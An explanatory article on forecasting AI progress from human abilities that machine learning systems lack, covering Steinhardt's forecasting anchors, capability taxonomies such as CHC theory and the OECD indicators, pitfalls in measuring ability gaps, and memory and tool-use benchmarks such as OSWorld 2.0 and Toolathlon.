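# Predicting AI progress from the human abilities that machine learning systems lack

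## What does it mean to predict AI progress from abilities that machines lack?

One way to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to list things that people do well and the best current systems do badly or not at all, then ask which of them machines will be able to do, in what order, and when. Each item on the list is an ability gap. Forecasters more often extrapolate a quantity that has been rising, such as a test score. Because a list of gaps starts from human abilities, it can include abilities for which there is no trend to extrapolate.

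In the blog post *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (January 2022), Jacob Steinhardt, then an assistant professor at UC Berkeley working on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs improve from data), listed three things that humans were good at and current systems were bad at. The first was mastery of external tools, such as calculators, search engines and programming. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, continued whatever text a user gave it and could not open a calculator to check a sum. The second was very efficient learning, such as learning a new subject by reading a textbook once. The third was long-term planning, meaning success at goals that take months. Steinhardt wrote that models far enough in the future would "presumably" have these sorts of capabilities, though how rapidly they would appear was unknown.

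Soon afterwards, in March 2023, OpenAI released plug-ins that let its next model, GPT-4, write Python code and call the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha, although *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think* describes this fix as not yet working. The inability to learn from a single reading has been much harder to fix because of how developers train these systems.

### How a model is trained and used

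A machine learning model is a very large mathematical function, and the adjustable numbers inside it are its weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights automatically, using a set of examples, a numerical score for how well the model did on each one, and an algorithm that makes small changes to the weights to improve the scores. Cold Takes' *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* illustrates this with an image task, where each example is a picture with a human-written label such as "bicycle" or "Beagle", and the model scores 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. A chess system doesn't need existing examples because it makes its own by playing, and it scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

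Language models go through both kinds of training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model's weights are adjusted to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, such as code that passes its tests. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* (2026) that language models and game-playing agents both learn in the same way, from evaluative feedback, and differ mainly in how much work it takes to produce that feedback.

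According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, each skill that developers train this way takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example solutions and scoring guides. The model then attempts every task hundreds to thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed, even as it talks with users. Further training on new material can make the model abruptly lose what it knew before. Researchers first saw this failure in tiny models more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. During use, a model can pick up a task from material in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. GPT-3 became famous for this. Given a few examples of an unfamiliar task, it could often complete the next one, but its weights did not change, so nothing it picked up carried over to the next conversation.

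An agent is a model that repeatedly issues a command, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses the next command. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands, keeps notes in files and supplies instructions. A good harness can make a model look much more capable, which complicates any claim about what "AI" can do. For example, Google reported that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that without more detail outsiders could not separate the model's contribution from the effort put into the prompt.

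### From "people can" to "machines will"

Steinhardt's "presumably" leaves the argument unstated. For some ability X, it seems to go like this:

1. People do X, so X is physically possible, and at modest cost.
2. X is useful, so developers will pursue it.
3. Nothing in current methods rules X out.
4. So X will probably come.

The possibility claim is about as safe as claims in forecasting get. The part about modest cost is softer. Take the common comparison between a teenager, who learns to drive in around thirty hours, and a self-driving car company with its mountains of data. The post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the thirty hours come on top of "a roughly two decade-long pretraining run", namely the teenager's life so far. One could go further back and count evolution, which shaped the brain before the teenager was born. So the price of a human ability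 depends on where one starts counting. I don't think this sinks the premise

Twenty years of ordinary life, books and conversation contain far less text than pretraining data does, and engineers may be able to copy what evolution produced without repeating the process.

An ability belongs on the list only if it would be useful in a machine. People also hold grudges, but a commenter under *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* noted that someone who wants an AI to invent better solar cells gains nothing by giving it a drive for revenge. Tool use, quick study and planning over months are clearly useful. But customers pay for finished work, and if a developer can get that work done by buying more training data, it has less reason to build a model that learns from one book than the value of that ability would suggest.

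The claim about current methods is the one that experts dispute. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes deep learning models, the many-layered networks behind nearly all current AI, as big parametric curves fitted to large datasets, and lists trouble with novelty among their limitations. A fitted curve is reliable near its data and much less reliable away from it. If this description is right, mastering unfamiliar tasks quickly may require something other than a larger model. The conclusion could still hold, because developers can change their methods, but any early date for it would not. The timing would depend on a new idea, which nobody can schedule, rather than on how fast developers can buy more of the same training.

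The timing of the prediction therefore depends on the third premise, which, as stated above, barely constrains it. Let *p* be the chance that X arrives in any given year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it arrives within *n* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A forecaster who puts *p* at 50% gives X a 99.9% chance of arriving within ten years. Another who puts *p* at 2% gives it an 18% chance, which reaches 50% only after about 34 years. Both forecasters accept all four lines of the argument, and for both the probability of X approaches 100% as *n* grows.

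Many people have correctly predicted which technologies would arrive but been wrong about when. *Timing Technology* looks back at Stewart Brand's 1987 book on the MIT Media Lab, much of which describes what became ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. Few of the people in the book got rich from their foresight, and many had the right idea but were some years off. How hard a task is for people also doesn't determine the order in which machines will master it, since tasks that are hard for people have often been easy for machines and the reverse, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

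Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* applies the same method to whole jobs. It has the same limit, because a list of jobs gives a forecaster no information about timelines. The essay then considers where a current system would fail if it had to do the job unassisted. One example is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 in profit. The likely difficulties include choosing a good idea and knowing when to abandon it. These abilities are narrower than "running a business", and a forecaster has some hope of checking on them year by year.

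### Why not simply extend the trends?

If the list of human abilities can't predict timing, the obvious alternative is to look at trends in current systems. Steinhardt still uses the list because trends in machine learning often break. His 2022 post belongs to a series called *More Is Different for AI*, named after a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Steinhardt calls such changes emergence, and uses "phase transition" only for the sharp ones.

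*Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022) gives four examples from the field's past. One is that cheap storage made it practical to learn from data. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, and IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, almost forty years after Warren Weaver proposed the idea. Another is that faster hardware later made deep neural networks practical, since they perform worse than simpler methods when data and computing power are scarce but better when both are plentiful.

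The third example is in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Nobody designed GPT-2 or GPT-3 to do this, but the ability appeared as the models grew. On one translation test, GPT-3's score rose from 5 in the version with 100 million weights to 25 in the version with 400 million. The last example is grokking, an odd effect that Power and colleagues identified in 2021. They trained small networks on artificial logic and arithmetic problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks answered every training problem correctly but almost no new ones. After around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new problems suddenly began to climb, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

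Steinhardt dates the four changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and extrapolates, somewhat playfully, that trends should break more and more often. Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for such a pattern, and Steinhardt concedes that selection and recency probably bias the list, though he offers to bet on more such changes. He says that examples of emergence from other sciences shifted his views about as much as the four from machine learning. Emergence is common in biology, where a muscle does things that a few protein molecules cannot.

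An improvement that looks sudden on a graph can require a much larger model. Researchers usually plot ability against model size on a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis multiplies the size. The jump in GPT-3's translation score looks steep on such a graph, but it required a model four times as large.

Extrapolating a trend can show how much better a system will get at things it already does a little, but it can't predict an emergent ability while the score is still zero. A list of human abilities can fill some of these gaps by naming candidates. A careful list from 2018 could well have included learning a task from a few examples, since people do that every day, but nobody would have listed grokking. One commenter complained that Steinhardt's examples show only that such changes are hard to predict, not that a more philosophical approach predicts them better. The complaint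 was about thought experiments, but it also applies to lists of human abilities, and answering it would require a record of past forecasts.

Steinhardt does not abandon trends, either. *More Is Different for AI* also claims that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones.

### How much should people count?

Steinhardt calls a reference case of this sort an anchor, meaning something broadly similar to future AI systems that a forecaster can use to reason about them. Current machine learning is one anchor and humans are another. The third anchor, which the post's title refers to, is the ideal optimizer, a thought experiment about a system that pursues its objective perfectly. It leads to predictions that the other two suggest less readily. For example, if a model's objective is to produce probable text, that objective does not itself favor true text, so the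 model will repeat a popular falsehood. This anchor's weakness is that it ignores nearly everything specific about real neural networks.

People rely on the human anchor too readily because reasoning about machines as if they were people is persuasive. Steinhardt judges its track record "mixed at best". Some readers of *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* thought this far too harsh. One argued that people are almost the only known example of general intelligence, and that those who took the brain as their model had correctly expected neural networks to succeed and to need a long education. Another reader pointed to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways no person would notice but that make a network wildly misjudge what they show, as a sign that networks work in an alien way. The reply was that people shown adversarial images that look like noise can guess the network's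 answer more often than chance. That result makes human and machine vision look more alike, but a difference remains.

In a follow-up post, Steinhardt assigned a weight to each comparison. Current machine learning got 4, complex systems (such as brains, economies and ecosystems) 3, and thought experiments 2. Evolution got 0.5, the economy 0.4 and humans 0.3, with corporations, biological systems and non-human animals lower still. Humans therefore make up a little under 3% of the total. The top three weigh more because they are broad classes with many members, while humanity is a single example, and we can't tell from one example which of its features are typical. Steinhardt also suspected that people rely on the human comparison by default and need encouragement to use the others.

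A commenter found the exercise hard to understand without a more specific question, arguing that future systems will resemble humans in some respects and not in others, and that a general score might make it harder to think about particular cases. Steinhardt agreed that concrete disagreements are better, but said that rough weights quickly reveal differences people otherwise leave unstated.

The commenter has the better argument about ability gaps, because the right weight depends on the question. A weight of 0.3 is much too low for the question of whether a machine could ever learn a subject from one textbook, since people do it and a single example is enough to show that it is possible. But the human example gives no rate of progress to extrapolate, so a forecaster who wants to predict when a machine will do it has to rely on measurements of actual systems.

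## How do researchers identify a missing ability and measure the gap?

To measure how far a system is from a human ability, researchers first have to name the ability and define it in a way they can test. Steinhardt's three gaps came from his own reading of the field. Other researchers search more systematically, starting from theories of the human mind, the requirements of jobs, or the mistakes AI systems make.

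### Taxonomies of human cognition

For more than a century, psychologists have given people batteries of tests and checked which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one kind of puzzle also tend to do well on another, psychologists use a statistical technique called factor analysis to attribute both results to one underlying ability. The best-supported theory from this work, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), divides intelligence into about ten broad abilities, such as short-term memory and visual processing, and many narrow ones.

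CHC theory describes people, which is a problem when it is applied to machines. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo notes that two different skills can be grouped under one human ability simply because they occur together in people. Nearly everyone who can write a working computer program can also remember what they did yesterday, but a language model may only be able to write the program.

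José Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold therefore built a broader list in 2019. They merged the CHC abilities with topics from animal-cognition research, the main areas of AI research and two earlier lists of abilities for general AI. They kept two abilities separate if some system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. This left 14:

- memory
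- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- modelling other minds
- metacognition, or knowing how reliable one's own abilities are

Hernández-Orallo prefers to measure abilities rather than performance on tasks because success at one task is a poor guide to success at another. Computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s but took about twenty more years to match people at Go, and the programs that did so worked very differently from the chess programs.

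The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to go beyond listing human abilities and measure how far AI is from matching them. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine domains on scales from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a level 5 system would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. On the problem-solving scale, for example, a level 2 system solves technical problems stated in the field's own terms, a level 3 system can start from an everyday description, and a level 4 system can itself spot the problem in a complicated social situation. To be rated at a level, a system must consistently and reliably show most of the abilities described for that level.

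The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI as of November 2024. Experts put language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory at level 3, and social interaction, problem solving, metacognition, manipulation and robotic intelligence at level 2. Middling ratings were almost inevitable because the experts wrote the scales with the steps already achieved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top, so the ratings don't show that AI was about halfway to human ability everywhere. The experts also rated the best system in each domain, so no single system had the whole profile. For example, creativity reached level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google, while language models typically rated 2. The ratings are also two years old. In *From PISA to AI*, the OECD planned an update for early 2026.

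*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles one system at a time. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores each system on ten domains from CHC theory, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
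| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point rise comes from seeing and hearing, neither of which GPT-4 could do as tested. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The sample questions in that domain include recalling the name of someone the user introduced yesterday and applying a formatting standard agreed earlier in the week. A model with fixed weights will fail them if it starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones.

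As of August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scores listed only these two models, so the table doesn't show how a frontier model of late 2026 would score. In Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name ten faculties and explain how to test them, but they profile only hypothetical systems. They judge that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public hackathon to build the evaluations.

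### What jobs require

A missing ability may matter only to researchers. Starting from jobs avoids this problem, because employers already pay for the abilities that jobs require. Researchers usually use O*NET, a US database that describes the tasks and required abilities of about 900 occupations.

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* examines the teaching task of adapting methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests. It rates the task as requiring level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI's 2024 ratings fell short by two levels in language and problem solving and by three in social interaction. The OECD calls these judgments tentative, and the gaps are also rough measures because a step on one scale may not be as large as a step on another.

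In 2026 the OECD extended the method to whole occupations with an AI Capability Gap index, where a lower value means current AI is closer to what the job requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The OECD says the index measures exposure and does not predict job losses. A small total gap could still include one missing ability that stops AI from doing the job.

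Job descriptions also omit abilities that employers take for granted. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a lorry driver. Someone may test how well the driver drives, but nobody checks whether the driver can understand an order from the boss. Employers also assume that workers can remember last week's conversation, so a forecaster who worked only from job descriptions could easily miss that ability.

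### Working back from failures

Failures can expose these unstated abilities. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three of the best models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) to build a small web app for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of valid code for a board with draggable pieces, but they most often filled it with impossible positions, such as one in which it was White's turn and Black was already in check. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces draggable but would at least make sure that the app let someone practise endgames.

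The models could have avoided the error by checking the positions with software libraries that the app already used. Mineault and colleagues therefore blame weak metacognition, because the models didn't detect their own weaknesses, and low cognitive flexibility, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept using a bad strategy after repeated failures. This diagnosis is plausible, but a single failure can fit many explanations, and the authors acknowledge that developers may fix the problem before anyone reads about it.

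They also looked for a pattern across many tasks. If a model has the same chance at every step of making an error it can't recover from, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about 0.3 times as long as those it completes half the time. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 fit this pattern. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls more gradually with task length, as you would expect if a worker catches mistakes and recovers from them. Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio stayed about the same. The ratio therefore measures a gap between models and people that the 50% task length doesn't show, though it is still a guess that metacognition explains the gap.

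### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Nearly all the measures so far record skill, meaning how well a system does at the moment of the test. Skill is a poor guide to how a system will cope with something new, because developers can raise it with more training. François Chollet made this objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

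In simplified notation:

intelligence = average over tasks of D / (P + E)

Here *D* is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the test departs from what the system has prepared for. *P* is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it starts with, and *E* is the experience it gets while learning. Chollet's full formula measures all three using the lengths of computer programs, requires a set level of skill on each task, and can weight some tasks more than others.

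Suppose two systems learn a new board game, and each then wins 80 of 100 matches against the same opponent. They are equally skilled, but System A practised for 50 games and System B for 5,000. If both started with knowledge worth 50 games, and *D* is 1 for both, A scores 1/(50 + 50) = 0.01 and B scores 1/(50 + 5,000), or about 0.0002, so A learned roughly fifty times as efficiently. If A's developers had instead already trained it on similar games, giving it prior knowledge worth 5,000 games, its score would drop to 1/(5,000 + 50), the same as B's.

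The second calculation is harder for language models, because pretraining supplies an enormous *P* and nobody knows how much of it bears on a given task. The same problem arises with the teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours. The exact program lengths in Chollet's formula are also impossible to compute in general, so researchers try to hold parts of the formula fixed. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), keeps *E* small by using grid puzzles that a solver must work out from a few examples. The puzzles rely on basic concepts, such as objects, small numbers and simple shapes, so that *P* should be roughly equal for everyone.

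### How a test can hide a gap

Training a model on test questions can hide a gap in its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes inflate scores by training on items identical or very similar to those in a benchmark. In its framework, Google DeepMind calls for private test items and outside auditors. Even a private test can miss a gap, because a model can piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data without having the general ability the test is meant to measure.

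In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 NeurIPS lecture, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy, suggests that AI researchers learn from people who study infants and animals, whose subjects can't explain how they reached an answer. One method they could borrow is changing a test in ways that shouldn't matter. A 2023 paper found that GPT-3 matched or beat people at several kinds of analogy, including puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested people and GPT models on the same kind of puzzle with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse.

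Even a changed test may not show how the subject gets its answers. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry concluded that the ability was genuine, and Hans could perform even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answer, and questioners whose faces Hans couldn't see. Hans failed under both conditions. He had been reading tiny changes in people's expressions, which Pfungst could not suppress even when he tried. Mitchell considers this kind of control, which tests for an alternative explanation, perhaps the most important of the borrowed methods and the one that AI researchers most neglect.

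The same score can also mean different things for a person and a machine. A medical licensing exam works for people partly because no student can memorise anything close to every likely question. Mitchell's group gave people and models a simpler version of ARC and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for o3 and two other reasoning models. In the remaining cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples by accident, sometimes by using the numbers that stood for colours in the text version of the puzzle. Accuracy alone would have overstated the models' abstract reasoning.

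Finally, a high overall score can hide the complete lack of one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall and still have 0% on memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries averages that give more weight to low scores. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, rescaled to a maximum of 100, are 100 for text, 0 for sound, 25 for vision and 50 for combining senses. Their ordinary average is 43.8. Their geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is only 1.9, and it would be 0 if the calculation didn't replace the 0 for sound with a tiny positive number.

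This remedy goes too far, because a geometric mean applied strictly to the ten domain scores gives both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, which hides all the progress between them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that the scorer chooses the weights, how to combine the scores and how to adapt human tests. The full profile of domain scores avoids the disputes over weights and combining scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the total.

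### How a test can create a gap

The choice of human baseline can make the gap look too small or too large. Suppose a model answers 75% of the questions on a test correctly. The gap disappears if the baseline is hurried online workers who score 65%, and looks large if it is specialists who score 95%. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system. Researchers would then report the share of these adults that the system outperforms.

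The AGI score uses a stricter standard than its definition suggests. A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every domain tested, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. GPT-5's score of 57 therefore doesn't mean it is 43 points below a typical graduate.

A system can also have an ability but fail to show it. Jean Piaget concluded that infants under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Many later psychologists argue that the infants do know, but forget to look or can't coordinate the movements. Psychologists call this a difference between competence and performance. Mitchell saw something similar when the models received ARC-style puzzles as pictures. They solved few, but in some cases they stated the right rule and failed because they misjudged the size of the grid. Someone who counted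 only correct grids would have mistaken these visual errors for failures of reasoning. Poor prompts can also hide an ability, and so can chance, since a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

The harness makes the largest difference, as tests of memory show. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 without a memory system scored zero on tasks that depended on earlier sessions. With added memory software, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reached 95.6% on LongMemEval, a test of recall from long chat histories. Using eight different models with the same software changed the score by at most 3.4 points, so the score depended mostly on the software. *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models in stages. Given the right memories, they answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When they had to record, update and find the memories themselves, the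 average fell to 47.7% for models with publicly available weights and 57.4% for proprietary ones. Recording was a particular weakness, and the models with publicly available weights saved only about 15% of what they should have.

These tests differ in difficulty, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who asks whether AI can remember could find a total gap, almost none, or a large one, depending on the test and the software around the model. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since that is what people use and its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They acknowledge that a history test no longer measures what a system remembers if the system can search the internet. Forecasters would find it more useful to have results both with and without the surrounding software, because better software can close the first gap without closing the second.

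### Testing the next model

Careful testing takes time. In 2007 researchers reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that infants' choices followed the bouncing. The original lead author disputed this explanation in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Researchers could keep testing the claim for 17 years because infants changed little in that time, but developers replace AI models within months.

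A reported failure therefore needs the model's name and a date, and someone has to repeat the test on the model's successor. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. They add that a measured capability doesn't expire in the same way, because later models add to it. ARC-AGI-3 is a version of Chollet's test made of unfamiliar interactive environments. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

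Testers should ask related questions as well as repeating the original one, because once a failure becomes public, the question and its solution can enter the next model's training data, or developers can fix that one case. If a new model builds the chess app correctly, a tester should also ask for a checkers app and a bridge tutor, to see whether the model now checks its own work or has only learned about chess endgames. The tester should also run the new model in the old harness at least once, because otherwise an improvement in the harness software may be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

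## How flexibly can AI systems use tools?

The first of Steinhardt's three gaps was mastery of external tools. This covers at least four abilities, and someone can have one without the others.

The most basic form of tool use is operating a familiar tool, as an accountant does after ten years with the same spreadsheet program. Learning an unfamiliar tool from its documentation is harder, and people seldom do it by reading alone. The annotators who wrote most of the tasks for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer work from the research group XLANG Lab, first had to learn the professional software involved. They watched YouTube tutorials, read the official documentation and tried things out.

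People also make tools. An analyst writes a script to rename files, and a carpenter builds a jig to cut the same angle fifty times. Finally, people improvise with physical objects, for example by fishing keys out of a drain with a coat hanger. Steinhardt's examples came from computing, where machines have also advanced furthest.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so the harness has to run the tool for it. Suppose a user wants to know 4,817 × 392:

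1. Before the conversation starts, the harness puts a description of each tool into the prompt, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes.
2. Instead of an answer, the model writes a request in a fixed format that names the calculator and gives "4817 * 392" as the input.
3. The harness recognises the format, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
4. The harness adds the result, 1,888,264, to the prompt.
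5. The model continues from the longer prompt. It can now write the answer or request another tool.

A model can use any other program the same way it uses a calculator. For a search engine, its request is a query and the result is a list of pages; for a programming environment, the request is code. To operate a desktop, the model requests mouse clicks and keystrokes, and the harness sends back screenshots. Because the weights stay fixed, the model's skill with a tool must come from its training or the prompt.

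### From a calculator to a whole computer

The loop takes little code to build, but getting a model to use it well was the research problem. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to choose which tool to call, when to call it, what input to give it and how to use the result. Models of the time did poorly at arithmetic and factual lookups, which much simpler programs handle easily. Toolformer could use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. It needed only a handful of demonstrations for each tool, and it often matched much larger models on tasks it had not been trained for.

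*Toolformer* appeared in February 2023, thirteen months after Steinhardt's list, and OpenAI's plug-ins followed a month later. In both cases engineers had connected each tool to the model in advance. People don't need that help, because they can use any program through a screen and a mouse.

*OSWorld*, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether models can carry out tasks on a computer. Each of its 369 tasks has an instruction, a saved desktop with certain files and windows already open, and a script that inspects the computer afterwards to check whether the task was done. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent works from screenshots and can act only through the mouse, the keyboard and the windows on the screen. People completed about 72% of the tasks. The best model completed 12%, mainly because it had trouble locating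 things on the screen and didn't know how the programs worked.

By July 2026, the best agents scored above 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a later version of OSWorld, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using only the graphical interface and the top agent of any kind at 90.2%.

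Machines have passed the human baseline, but that baseline is low. People failed more than a quarter of the tasks, even though the median task takes a person about two minutes. Either many of them didn't know the programs or some tasks were flawed, and an experienced user would probably do better. Agents were also slower than people on the same tasks at first, according to a 2025 comparison cited in *cua-speedrun* (2026).

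### Work that takes an hour or two

XLANG Lab built OSWorld 2.0 because two-minute tasks reveal little about whether an agent can do real office work. The benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the company's guidelines, fill in an outdated web portal, match emailed receipts to bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

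Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The strict score counts only the tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score averages the credit it earns for the checkpoints it passes. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% strict and 54.8% partial, although it scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, reports 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial.

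Part of that rise came from changes to the test. Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.6% in July and 75.4% when Anthropic ran it again on revised tasks with corrected grading. The strict score also depends on who runs the test. Anthropic measured 39.6% for Opus 5, while Snorkel AI, a company that helped create the benchmark, got 31.4%, according to Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results. The best models of autumn 2026 therefore finished between three and four tasks in ten. XLANG Lab reports how long people need for the tasks but not how often they succeed. However, two annotators worked through each task from start to finish before it entered the benchmark, so a person can do all of them.

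The two scores together show that Fable 5.1's errors are concentrated in some of the tasks. If it had a 78% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would pass all 27 in about one task in a thousand. It actually finished about four tasks in ten and earned an average of 62% of the credit on the rest. If the agent were merely a bit clumsy with the mouse, its errors would be spread more evenly.

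XLANG Lab's own analysis of the models available in June supports this. The agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed information that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check, but they seldom failed at clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. One agent noticed that the computer had only about 398 MB of free disk space, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway, which filled the disk. These failures resemble the weak metacognition that Mineault and colleagues blamed for the broken chess app. None of the models whose results XLANG Lab plotted by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

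Speed no longer seems to be the main problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports a partial score of 72.6% at a simulated time of roughly 40 minutes per task. The median task takes a person more than twice as long, though the person finishes it. Cost was a more serious obstacle in June, when an attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72. Only one attempt in five succeeded, so each finished task cost about $350. Steel.dev's list also includes an agent from Simular, another company involved in the benchmark. The agent finished 28% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per finished task.

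### Finding and learning the right tool

An agent with five tools can read all five descriptions and pick one, but a company may have hundreds of tools with similar names and overlapping functions. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) criticised earlier tests for offering models tools from only about ten servers, which made finding the right one unrealistically easy. MCP stands for the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for describing tools to models that lets testers connect a model to many real services without writing a separate link for each.

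*MCP-Atlas* (2026) mixes the tools each task needs with plausible but useless ones. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), better known as Toolathlon, combines many tools with longer tasks and vague instructions like those real users give. AutomationBench, from the workflow automation company Zapier, places the agent in a simulated firm, where it must search for the right commands, make dozens of interdependent calls and obey the firm's written policies. Anthropic reported results on all three in July 2026, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives newer ones for AutomationBench.

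| Benchmark | Size | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 1,000 tasks, 220 tools | 82.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 85.8% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| Toolathlon | 108 tasks, over 600 tools | 38.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, October 2025) | 80.6% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| AutomationBench | 47 apps | 26.0% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |

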